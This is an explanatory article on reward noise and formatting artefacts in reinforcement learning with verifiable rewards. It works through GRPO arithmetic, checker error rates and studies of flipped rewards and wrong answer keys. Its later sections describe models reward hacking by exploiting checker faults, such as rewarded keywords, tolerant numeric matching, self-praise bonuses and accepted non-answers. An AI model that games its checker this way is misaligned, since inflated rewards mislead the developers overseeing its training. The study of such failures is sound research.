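# Reward noise and formatting artefacts in reinforcement learning of language models

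## From generated text to a training signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by having a program check each response and using the result as the reward. A language model first learns from existing text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). In RLVR, the model writes its own text, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics and code, where an answer key or a set of tests already exists. Gupta and Joshi (2026), who survey 58 studies of such programs and their errors in *Checking the Checkers*, describe RLVR as the basis of most open reasoning models.

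*Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". It kept the objective of an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, but replaced the learned reward model with a verification function, which returns a fixed reward if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The function has to find the answer in free text, sometimes pages of it, before checking it. The reward therefore depends on where and how the model wrote its answer as well as on whether the answer is right. Reward noise is the resulting mismatch between the function's rewards and the actual correctness of the answers. Formatting artefacts are changes in how a model writes, and in how accurate it appears to be, that come from the function's sensitivity to layout.

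### One question through the loop

Take the question "A ticket costs 7 dollars. How much do 6 tickets cost?" The answer key holds 42.

The training code first puts the question into a prompt with formatting instructions. The prompt in *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to reason inside think tags, give the final number inside answer tags, write fractions and formulas in LaTeX (a typesetting language used for mathematics) and close with an end marker. As in a web page's code, "think" in angle brackets opens the reasoning, and "/think" in angle brackets closes it. The main alternative to answer tags is \boxed{}, a LaTeX command that draws a frame around its contents. The system prompt in *When2Think* (2026) specifies it for the final answer. *Learning to Correct* (2026) uses \boxed{} for mathematics and answer tags for routes through a maze.

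The model then generates its response token by token. The working between the think tags is its chain of thought, and one complete response is a rollout. Because the model draws each token at random from a probability distribution, the same prompt yields different rollouts, and the training code collects several per question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used 64 and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 16; both papers are from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For the ticket question, some rollouts might add 7 and 6 and box 13. Others might multiply, and one of these may end with \boxed{42} and another with a sentence like "so the total is 42 dollars". Verma (2026) uses the second ending as an example in *What Broke & Why*, a book of lessons from training runs.

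Next, a program (or sometimes a second model) decides whether the response counts as correct. This is the checker, which many papers call a verifier. Its answer extractor finds the final answer in the text, and the method varies between papers. Verma's extractor checks that the response has exactly one box opening, then counts opening and closing braces to find the end of the contents. If it finds no usable box, the rollout counts as unparseable and receives no reward. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) instead takes the last box in the response. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, *Tulu 3* ignores boxes and takes the last number in the response.

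These rules disagree even on the ticket question. Every rollout in the table below reaches the right answer.

| How the rollout ends | Exactly one box | Last box | Last number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| \boxed{42} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "so the total is 42 dollars" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| \boxed{42}, then "check: 42 / 7 = 6" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| \boxed{13}, then "no, multiply" and \boxed{42} | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*When2Think* describes a more tolerant option called Math-Verify. This checking library tries a ranked list of parsing rules and accepts plain text as well as LaTeX, so it has a fair chance of recognising an unboxed 42. Verma uses the same library to compare answers but keeps the strict extractor in front of it, because an extractor that searches for a number will sometimes reward the wrong one. In one of Verma's own evaluations, a 512-token limit cut responses off before they reached the box, and a fallback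 pattern picked up numbers from the middle of the working, which made a sound model look broken. With thinking mode off, a 2,048-token limit and boxed-only extraction, the model scored 90.5%. The strict rule guards against such errors but gives "42 dollars" a zero.

The checker then compares the extracted text with the key. Yang and colleagues ignore case and, where possible, compare the two as numbers, with a small tolerance. Math-Verify compares mathematical values, so 1/2 matches 0.5. The result is converted to a number, normally 1 or 0, which is the only information the training algorithm receives about whether the answer was right.

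### What eight rollouts teach

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is the training algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. It scores each rollout against the other rollouts for the same question:

A = (r − mean) / std

Here r is the rollout's reward, and mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The result A is the advantage. If it is positive, the update makes the rollout more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. GRPO gives every token in the rollout the same advantage, so the algorithm has no means of praising the arithmetic and faulting the last line. (The full loss also limits how far one update can move a probability and, in its original form, divides by the length of the response, which matters for how long responses become.)

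Suppose the model produces eight rollouts for the ticket question. Four state the right answer, but one of them ends "so the total is 42 dollars", and the extractor accepts only boxed answers. Three rollouts therefore score 1 and five score 0. The mean score is 3/8 = 0.375. The average squared distance from the mean is (3 × 0.625² + 5 × 0.375²) / 8 = 0.234, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.484. A rewarded rollout gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29, and an unrewarded one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77.

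| Rollouts | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if the unboxed 42 had counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 right, boxed | 1 | +1.29 | +1.00 |
| 1 right, no box | 0 | −0.77 | +1.00 |
| 4 wrong | 0 | −0.77 | −1.00 |

The correct unboxed response gets the same advantage as a wrong one, −0.77. That advantage applies to every token in the response, including the step where the model worked out that 6 × 7 = 42. The error also raises the other seven advantages, so the correct boxed answers are reinforced more than they should be and the wrong answers are penalized less.

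On balance, the model still learns to multiply. If we treat the rollouts as equally long and their shared steps as identical, the four correct rollouts together receive roughly 3 × 1.29 − 0.77 = +3.10, compared with +4.00 with an extractor that recognised all four. Correct working is therefore still reinforced, at about three quarters of the strength. The model also learns to box its answer, because layout alone determines whether a correct rollout receives +1.29 or −0.77.

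If boxes were rarer and only one of the four correct rollouts had one, that rollout would get +2.65 and the other three −0.38 each. The four correct rollouts would receive only +1.51 in total, and the boxed one would get twice as much as each boxed rollout in the first example. If none had a box, all eight rewards would be 0, equal to the mean, and the group would provide no training signal even though four answers were right. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator so that this case gives 0 and not a division error.) A model that never uses the required layout therefore gets no credit for solving problems, while one that uses it occasionally is strongly reinforced for using it.

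In GRPO, the size of the reward for a correct answer doesn't affect the advantages, because the mean and standard deviation scale with it. *Tulu 3*, which trained with a different algorithm, used a reward of 10 for a correct answer, but in GRPO rewards of 10 and 0 would give the same advantages as 1 and 0. How the standard deviation is computed does matter slightly, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Some software divides by one less than the group size, which would change +1.29 and −0.77 to +1.21 and −0.72. The signs stay the same, and the unboxed answer still gets the same advantage as the wrong ones.

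### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

The *DeepSeek-R1* recipe, published in January 2025, made RLVR popular. DeepSeek trained the paper's first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from a base model and skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked examples. The prompt template described a conversation in which an assistant reasons inside think tags and then answers inside answer tags. Apart from this layout, DeepSeek deliberately gave no guidance on how to reason.

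The reward combined an accuracy reward for correct results with a format reward for enclosing the reasoning in think tags. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a specified form, such as a box, so that a rule could check it. For programming problems, the checker ran the code against test cases. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because they are hard to verify. *DeepSeek-R1* justifies the format reward by interpretability and ease of later analysis. DeepSeek added the two rewards with equal weight, so a wrong answer in the right tags still received some reward.

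Later work kept this sum mostly unchanged. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for accuracy and 1 for format. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, lists both an accuracy reward and a format reward in its example of the R1 recipe.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Better formatting alone could hardly explain the final figure, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a model that cannot solve the problems will rarely guess them. The starting figure is harder to interpret, because if the scoring program requires a particular layout, the base model gets no credit for a correct answer in the wrong place. Part of the rise would then come from the model learning where to put its answer.

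DeepSeek used rules instead of a neural network to judge answers because it had observed that neural reward models are open to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that the model being trained finds responses that score well without being good. Retraining the reward model also takes computing power and complicates the process. A reward model trained on human preferences is a neural network that learns from pairs of responses in which people marked one as better, and then scores any new response. It needs no answer key and has no written rules that an engineer could inspect.

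DeepSeek's evidence comes from the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, which did use a preference model, for helpfulness in general conversation. Another DeepSeek model, rather than people, judged the pairs of responses used to train it. In the run that *DeepSeek-R1* reports, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell, so DeepSeek confined preference rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second stage of reinforcement learning. This is good evidence against training for long on a learned judgement of helpfulness. It is weaker evidence against using a neural checker for the much narrower job of comparing an answer with a key.

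### Intended and emitted reward

A rule is still a proxy for what its designer wants. Gupta and Joshi write r* for the reward the designer intends and r̃ for the reward the checker gives. For the rollout that ends "so the total is 42 dollars", r* is 1 and r̃ is 0. The r in the GRPO formula is always r̃, so the algorithm reinforces whatever the checker accepts.

The two rewards can diverge at several points in the loop. The answer key may be wrong. The extractor may miss the answer or pick up the wrong text, and the comparison may not match two forms of the same number. In some set-ups, the model can also tamper with the program that grades it.

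The designer also chooses the intended reward, r*, which usually depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A designer who cares about sound reasoning too would set r* to 0 for a rollout that reaches 42 through two errors that cancel out, but a checker that looks only at the box would give it 1. If other software will later read the model's answers only from boxes, a designer might reasonably intend a reward of 0 for a missing box. The −0.77 would then not be a mistake, although it would still train the model on layout rather than multiplication.

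## How answer checkers make mistakes, and what random mistakes cost

A checker can be wrong in two directions. A false positive is a wrong response that the checker rewards, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects, such as the unboxed 42. In terms of the intended reward r* and the emitted reward r̃, the two error rates are:

FPR = P(r̃ = 1, given r* = 0)

FNR = P(r̃ = 0, given r* = 1)

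The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that it rejects. The share of rejections that are mistakes depends on both rates and on how often the model is right. For a checker with an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 2%, about 9% of rejections are mistakes if half of the model's responses are correct, and about 48% are mistakes if 90% are correct. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. This figure is a share of rejections, but it is easy to misread as an FNR.

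They also list error rates for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

The error rates don't show whether the errors follow a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and not on the question or the text of the response. A grading server that loses one request in twenty makes random errors. A systematic error does depend on the question or the text. For example, an extractor makes systematic errors if it gives every unboxed answer a zero. If one correct answer in twenty is unboxed before training, the server and the extractor both start with an FNR of 5%. The server's rate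 will stay at 5%, while the extractor's will fall as the model learns to use boxes.

### How much of the signal survives

Suppose the errors are random. A correct response then earns 1 − FNR on average, and a wrong one earns FPR. One line covers both cases:

E[r̃] = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × r* = FPR + J × r*

The factor J = 1 − FPR − FNR is called Youden's index. It is the share of correct responses that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong responses that it accepts. A perfect checker has a J of 1, a coin toss has a J of 0, and J is negative if the checker accepts wrong responses more readily than correct ones.

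GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. If a share s of the group is correct, the expected average is FPR + J × s, and the subtraction leaves:

E[r̃ − mean] = J × (r* − s)

The constant FPR has dropped out, because every rollout receives it. What remains is the error-free signal multiplied by J.

For the checker above, J = 1 − 0.02 − 0.10 = 0.88. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct. On average, a correct rollout gets a reward of 0.90 and a wrong one gets 0.02, so the group average is 0.46. Subtracting the group average leaves +0.44 for correct rollouts and −0.44 for wrong ones, which is 88% of the signal a perfect checker would give (+0.50 and −0.50).

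GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which the errors also change, so the same checker can weaken learning by quite different amounts on different questions. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for large groups, the expected difference in advantage between a correct and a wrong rollout is J / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the emitted rewards. On a question that the model solves half the time, the errors barely change σ, from 0.500 to 0.498, so 88% of the difference still remains. On a question that it solves 90% of the time, the false negatives raise σ from 0.30 to 0.39 and the difference falls from 3.33 to 2.25, so only 68% remains.

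### An audit of four checkers

The derivation assumes random errors, but a rule-based checker gives the same text the same verdict every time, so most of its mistakes are systematic. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) investigates which kinds of text cause them. Xin took answers from standard mathematics datasets, plus some synthetic ones, and rewrote them without changing their mathematical meaning. The checker then compared each rewrite with the original, so any rejection was a false negative and nobody had to judge individual cases. Other rewrites changed the meaning on purpose to catch false positives. The audit used 4,990 answers and 43 rewriting rules, and produced 307,420 verdicts from four configurations.

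| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Text normalizer of the kind used in *DeepSeekMath* | 95.2% |
| Cascade: exact text, then numerical value, then algebra | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify reading LaTeX (its default) | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify reading plain expressions | 53.8% |

Whitespace and punctuation, rather than difficult mathematics, accounted for 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's default configuration. It accepted \frac{1}{2}, the LaTeX for one half, but rejected the same text followed by a full stop or a line break. The plain-expression configuration also rejected \dfrac{1}{2}, which prints the same fraction in a larger size, and (a+5)(b+2) when its brackets had LaTeX resizing commands. The text normalizer handled punctuation better but rejected about a quarter of the rewrites that involved fractions and decimals.

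The cascade never rejected equivalent rewrites, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of them. Training code that scores a crash as 0 would turn these cases into false negatives too.

These percentages are not the false negative rates of a training run, because models do not produce all the rewrites equally often. For example, a model that boxes its answer will usually put the full stop outside the box, where the extractor discards it. Xin also scored each configuration only on the forms it is supposed to handle, so the four percentages come from somewhat different sets of rewrites. Without the 2,000 synthetic answers, the range narrows to between 57.5% and 88.3%. The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs. This is probably the most important finding for comparing papers, because an author who reports only "we used Math-Verify" has left out a setting that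 can change whether an answer is marked correct.

Xin also found one clear false positive. The cascade accepts any number within 0.01% of the key, so it accepts 10,001 when the key is 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the key was below 10,000 and accepted every one that it judged when the key was 10,000 or more. The overall acceptance rate of 16.0% combines these two groups.

### Training with random errors

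To isolate random errors, researchers start from a checker that they trust and corrupt its verdicts on purpose. Rad and colleagues did this for Python programming problems, with unit tests as the trusted checker. They first worked out what should happen. If p is the probability that the model produces a wrong response to a question, their simplest model of GRPO gives:

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

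Here η is the learning rate. Apart from J and the minus sign, everything on the right is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction of change. Wrong responses die out if J is above 0 and take over if J is below 0. If J is 0, the model drifts. A smaller positive J slows learning but leads to the same end point, which is what the paper means by "rate, not fate".

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, with eight rollouts per question and five runs per setting. The model started at about 12.8% accuracy on held-out problems.

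| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The directions match the prediction. In the last row, a checker that accepted wrong programs only slightly more often than correct ones almost eliminated the model's ability to solve the problems.

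The experiment gives less support to the claim about the end point. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, and Rad and colleagues leave open where the noisy runs would finish. By then, the J = 0.7 run had made 73% of the clean run's gain, and the J = 0.3 runs had made 40% and 23%. Egashira and colleagues found better evidence that noise only delays learning. In their experiment on sums of decimal numbers, runs with moderate random noise ended close to the clean one. Even in theory, the claim can fail when training includes a KL penalty, a common term that pulls the model back towards its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that the model then settles where this pull balances the reward. That point depends on J, so longer training need not close the gap.

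False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J, with the model reaching 14.6% against 16.0%. The standard deviation of the rewards may explain this. On a question that the model solves 13% of the time, a checker that rejects 70% of correct programs rewards about 4% of all rollouts, while one that accepts 70% of wrong programs rewards 74%. The rarer reward has the smaller standard deviation, so GRPO magnifies it more. In groups of eight, this makes the difference in advantage between correct and wrong programs about a quarter larger with the first checker. But the arithmetic is symmetrical, so the order would reverse on a question that the model solves 87% of the time. Rad and colleagues' own formula for late training also favours the checker without false negatives. Results from one weak model are not enough to conclude that false positives are always the more harmful error.

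### The 40% result

The best-known evidence that training can tolerate noisy rewards comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network's estimate of the expected reward instead of the group average. For a random share of the questions, they flipped the reward of every rollout, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct answers 0. With 40% of the questions flipped, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, against 75.85% with clean rewards. With 50% flipped, training failed, as expected at J = 0.

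At 40% flips, J is only 0.2, yet the model kept about 95% of the clean run's gain, while the programming model kept less than half at J = 0.3. Another experiment by Lv and colleagues suggests a reason for the difference. They rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases such as "first I need to", without checking its answers, and accuracy still peaked at 70.21% before it declined. So most of the rise from 5% did not require any information about which answers were correct. As with R1-Zero, some of it could be the model learning to use the box. If we take 70.21% as the level the model can reach without such information, clean rewards added 5.6 points and flipped rewards added 1.8. By that measure, the noise removed about two-thirds of the benefit, a much larger loss than the scores of 72% and 76% suggest, although the fractions are rough because these are peak scores.

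Lv and colleagues limit their claim to models that already reason well. Llama-3.1-8B did worse than the Qwen models even with clean rewards, and it tolerated noise poorly. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Apparently, J alone does not determine the outcome, even when errors are random.

### Flipping one rollout or the whole group

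Lv and colleagues flipped rewards for whole questions because they expected flipping those for single rollouts to slow training without much effect on the final result. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two directly, both at a 10% noise rate, and found the opposite. They trained on short Python problems using GRPO with 16 rollouts per question, and scored each program by the share of its tests that it passed.

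| Model | Clean | Whole groups flipped | Single rollouts flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.864 |
| GLM4 9B | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.866 |

The entries are the best validation scores. The last column uses two runs for Qwen and one for GLM, so the size of the difference is uncertain, though it appears in both models.

The GRPO formula makes the result plausible. If every reward in a group flips, every advantage changes sign and keeps its size. With flip probability p, the average advantage is therefore (1 − 2p), or J, times the clean one, with no further factor from the standard deviation. When the model always solves a question, all 16 rewards are equal, so the clean advantages are 0, and they stay at 0 if the whole group flips. If each rollout instead flips independently with a probability of 10%, 81% of such groups will contain at least one flip. A lone flipped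 rollout gets an advantage of −3.87 for a correct program, while the other 15 get +0.26. These errors cancel out on average, but they make each update noisier, and they become more common as the model improves.

Whole-group noise did little measurable damage up to fairly high rates. For Qwen3 8B, the average score late in training stayed within 1 point of the clean run at noise rates up to 20%, though the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of almost 3 points. At 30%, the average was 2 points lower than in the clean run. At 40%, the peak score fell by 8 points.

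At a 50% error rate, the test results carry no information, yet the peak score averaged 0.60, up from 0.49 before training. Plesner and colleagues did not add errors to one part of the reward, a penalty of 0.25 for failing to put the program in a code block, so the model could still learn where to put its code. They say they cannot fully separate the formatting gains from the coding gains. The same problem applies to the clean run's rise from 0.49 to 0.90.

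### When the answer key is wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They corrupted the answer key, rather than the checker's verdicts, with wrong answers that the model had produced.

Zhu and Kang took their data from an earlier study, which had reported that a model trained entirely on wrong labels came within 5 points of clean training on MATH-500. They found that 16.4% of those "wrong" labels were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form, the same kind of false negative that Xin measured. After removing the correct labels, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems whose keys were all wrong. It scored 9.0 points below clean training on MATH-500, 10.0 below on AIME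 and 8.5 below on AMC, another series of school competitions. That was no better than rewarding the model only for using a box. It still solved more problems than the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, but fewer when each had several.

The ticket question shows why such labels do so much damage. Suppose the key gives 13, the result of adding 6 and 7 instead of multiplying them. Four of eight rollouts reach 42, three reach 13 and one reaches some other number. The checker rejects every correct rollout, so the FNR on this question is 100%. It accepts three of the four wrong ones, so the FPR is 75% and J is −0.75. The three rollouts that added get an advantage of +1.29, and the four that multiplied get −0.77. This repeats each time training returns to the question, and other questions with keys from the same model may well reward the same mistake. Zhu and Kang found that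 average rewards during training were 149% higher on the wrong labels than on clean ones, because the model already tended to give those answers.

Unlike a wrong answer key, a flipped reward goes to every wrong answer, whatever the mistake, so no particular misconception gains much. Flips are also unrelated to the question's content, so clean questions that call for the same reasoning push the other way, and they outweigh the flipped ones when fewer than 50% of rewards are flipped. Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a question came up, so even a single question got the right verdicts most of the time, whereas a wrong key stays wrong every time its question comes up.

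The headline claims also rest on different amounts of noise. Zhu and Kang's largest losses come from an answer key with no correct answers. With 10% wrong labels, the average loss across their benchmarks was 1.5 points. With 50%, the best of five modified versions of GRPO finished about 3 points below clean training on MATH-500, much like plain GRPO. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, flipping 40% of rewards lowered the score by 3.8 points. The models and algorithms differ, so the comparison is rough, but the results called "robust" and "destructive" involve losses of similar size.

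One of Zhu and Kang's results does not fit this account. When they trained on answer keys filled with random whole numbers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Rollouts should rarely match these keys, so most groups should contain no reward and provide no learning signal. The drop may occur because a single accidental match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, which strongly reinforces a lucky guess.

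Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of errors that people had made. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones. A noise-correction method that did not need to estimate the error rates from scratch had failed on the artificial labels, and it gave no consistent improvement here either.

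## Checker mistakes that a model can learn to exploit or avoid

A model can learn to avoid the checker's systematic errors, for example by boxing its answers, but it can also learn to trigger errors that reward wrong answers. J measured before training therefore poorly predicts how a run will end.

Egashira and colleagues studied this with sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such sums perfectly, so the researchers could add one chosen fault to a perfect checker and still measure true accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using four rollouts per question. Every question was new, so neither model could gain by memorizing answers. The table shows accuracy on 500 further sums.

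| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain \[ | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that lack \[ | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the key | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

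In LaTeX, \[ opens a formula on its own line, the most common layout in the run without faults. When the checker rejected correct answers containing \[, the models stopped writing it. The checker then made no more mistakes, and training continued as usual. Egashira and colleagues call this outcome "delay", meaning that accuracy lags behind the run without faults but ends up close to it. They put the opposite fault in the same category, although it left OLMo 8.9 points short and 500 steps are too few to show that OLMo would have caught up.

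Rewarding the word "Certainly" made accuracy rise and then plateau below the clean run. Once all four rollouts contain the word, they all score 1 and every advantage is 0, so the model gets no signal to improve its arithmetic. By then the faulty checker's score would be near 100%, while Qwen got 64.3% of the sums right. Qwen had kept its ability to do the sums, since with 16 attempts per question it solved 90.0% of them at least once, compared with 91.0% after clean training.

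Rewarding "python" caused a collapse, in which true accuracy falls during training. Even with 16 attempts, Qwen solved only 4.0% of the sums after this training, compared with 86.2% before. The three outcomes also appeared in repeat runs with different random seeds, with two other training algorithms and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Accepting near misses

Accepting approximate answers is probably the most realistic of these faults, because numerical checkers often allow some tolerance. In the runs above, the false positive rate reached almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every rollout then received the reward, and learning stalled.

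Egashira and colleagues also cut the accepted range in half, so that the checker accepted wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than one with the full range, but it did more damage, especially to OLMo. They argue that a one-sided range steadily pushes the model towards overestimating or underestimating, whereas errors on both sides of the correct answer favour neither direction.

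The starting model also matters. With the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, larger tolerances led to collapse. Accuracy held at a plateau only when the tolerance was 0.01%, as in the cascade that Xin audited. The model could already get close to the right answer, so a tolerant checker gave it little extra reward for getting the last digits right.

### A keyword brings a manner of writing with it

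The two keywords had such different effects because they led the models to write different kinds of answers. With "Certainly", the models opened with a polite phrase and then worked through the sum correctly. With "python", they wrote code and, because they couldn't run it, guessed its output. In one example, the code adds and subtracts the right numbers, but the output block gives −33.054 instead of the correct answer, 79.637.

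To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all responses y that contain t

A* is the advantage a response would get from a perfect checker. C(t) is positive if responses with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group, and negative if they tend to be worse.

Suppose a model produces eight rollouts for the ticket question, four right and four wrong. The true advantage is +1 for each right rollout and −1 for each wrong one. Four rollouts contain "Certainly", and three of those are right. Four contain "python", and only one of those is right.

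| Trigger | Right, with trigger | Wrong, with trigger | Conditional advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Certainly" | 3 | 1 | (3 − 1) / 4 = +0.5 |
| "python" | 1 | 3 | (1 − 3) / 4 = −0.5 |

If the checker accepts every response with the trigger, training will make the trigger more common. Suppose the model ends up using it every time, and each style of answer stays as accurate as it was. Accuracy then rises from 50% to 75% if the trigger is "Certainly" and falls to 25% if it is "python". In both cases every rollout earns the reward, so training has no signal left to improve accuracy. Accuracy in the real "python" runs fell well below 25%, presumably because the model almost never gets the decimals right when it guesses the output of code it hasn't run.

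The trigger's initial frequency matters as well. Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo about 60 times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
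| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage generally led to a plateau, even when they were fairly rare, because they spread along with correct answers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. The model trained on "Reason step by", a phrase from the prompt, ended up copying the prompt over and over without giving an answer. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear and do no harm.

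That last result is a little surprising, since the faulty checker rewards every response that contains the phrase. A likely reason is that, at a frequency of 5.9%, about 78% of groups of four contain no such response. In those groups, training strengthens whatever other styles lead to correct answers.

Conditional advantage can be estimated before training from a sample of the model's responses, but only if someone knows which trigger to look for and which responses in the sample are correct.

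### Which faults a model finds first

The pattern is similar when language models act as judges. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and health questions. One judge scored each response, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a chosen irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. Because the two scores were separate, the researchers could see when the model started to exploit the bonus.

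They measured how strongly each feature was associated with success using an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful response has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one has it. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful responses. In the toy example, "Certainly" has an odds ratio of 9 and "python" has an odds ratio of 1/9.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
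| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Set layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, the model learned features earlier when they correlated more strongly with success. This is the order we would expect from conditional advantage, though six runs is a small sample. In the other two settings, a fixed layout for health answers and blessing phrases for instructions, the model never exploited the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that it produced these features too rarely. The layout bonus also took longer to exploit fully once the model had found it. When asked directly for that layout, Qwen3-4B got it right only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

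In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which fault a model would exploit first. For each of 14 kinds of empty or evasive response, they multiplied how often the starting model produced it by how often the judge accepted it (the judge's false positive rate). In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the kind with the highest product. The false positive rate alone predicted the correct kind in only 6 of those runs. None of these responses contained a real answer, so conditional advantage would have done little to tell them apart.

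All 12 runs used hard questions, which the untrained model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO gives rare rewards more weight, and Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted non-answer carried about 2.6 times as much weight on hard questions as on easy ones. Their small model almost never produced such responses by itself, so they first planted examples in its training data. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the formula than for any estimate of how often this happens in ordinary training.

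### Patterns that are hard to reproduce

A systematic false positive does little harm if the model can't find a way to trigger it. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that accepted wrong answers when the response length fell within a certain range. In most runs, the false positive rate stayed below 0.3 and training was only slower, because hitting a particular length is harder than adding a word. Wider ranges were easier to hit, which pushed the rate to about 0.5 and made training plateau at a lower level. A range around 300 was also easy to exploit, because responses settle at about that length even under a perfect checker.

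The "python" fault was much less harmful when it worked only some of the time. When the checker accepted 80% of wrong responses containing the keyword, training was slow but did not fully collapse, and Qwen began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models ignored the keyword and finished close to the clean run. A plausible reason is that a correct sum always earns the reward, so doing the arithmetic earns more reward once the model is right more often than the trick works. The instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault that ruined the base model did not affect it.

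Gupta and Joshi describe naturally occurring checker faults in programming, where incomplete unit tests accepted some wrong programs. These errors raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20 points, so the reward overstated the model's progress. The rate of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow over 800 steps. Passing such tests with a wrong program probably requires a different mistake for each problem, which gives the model no single habit to learn.

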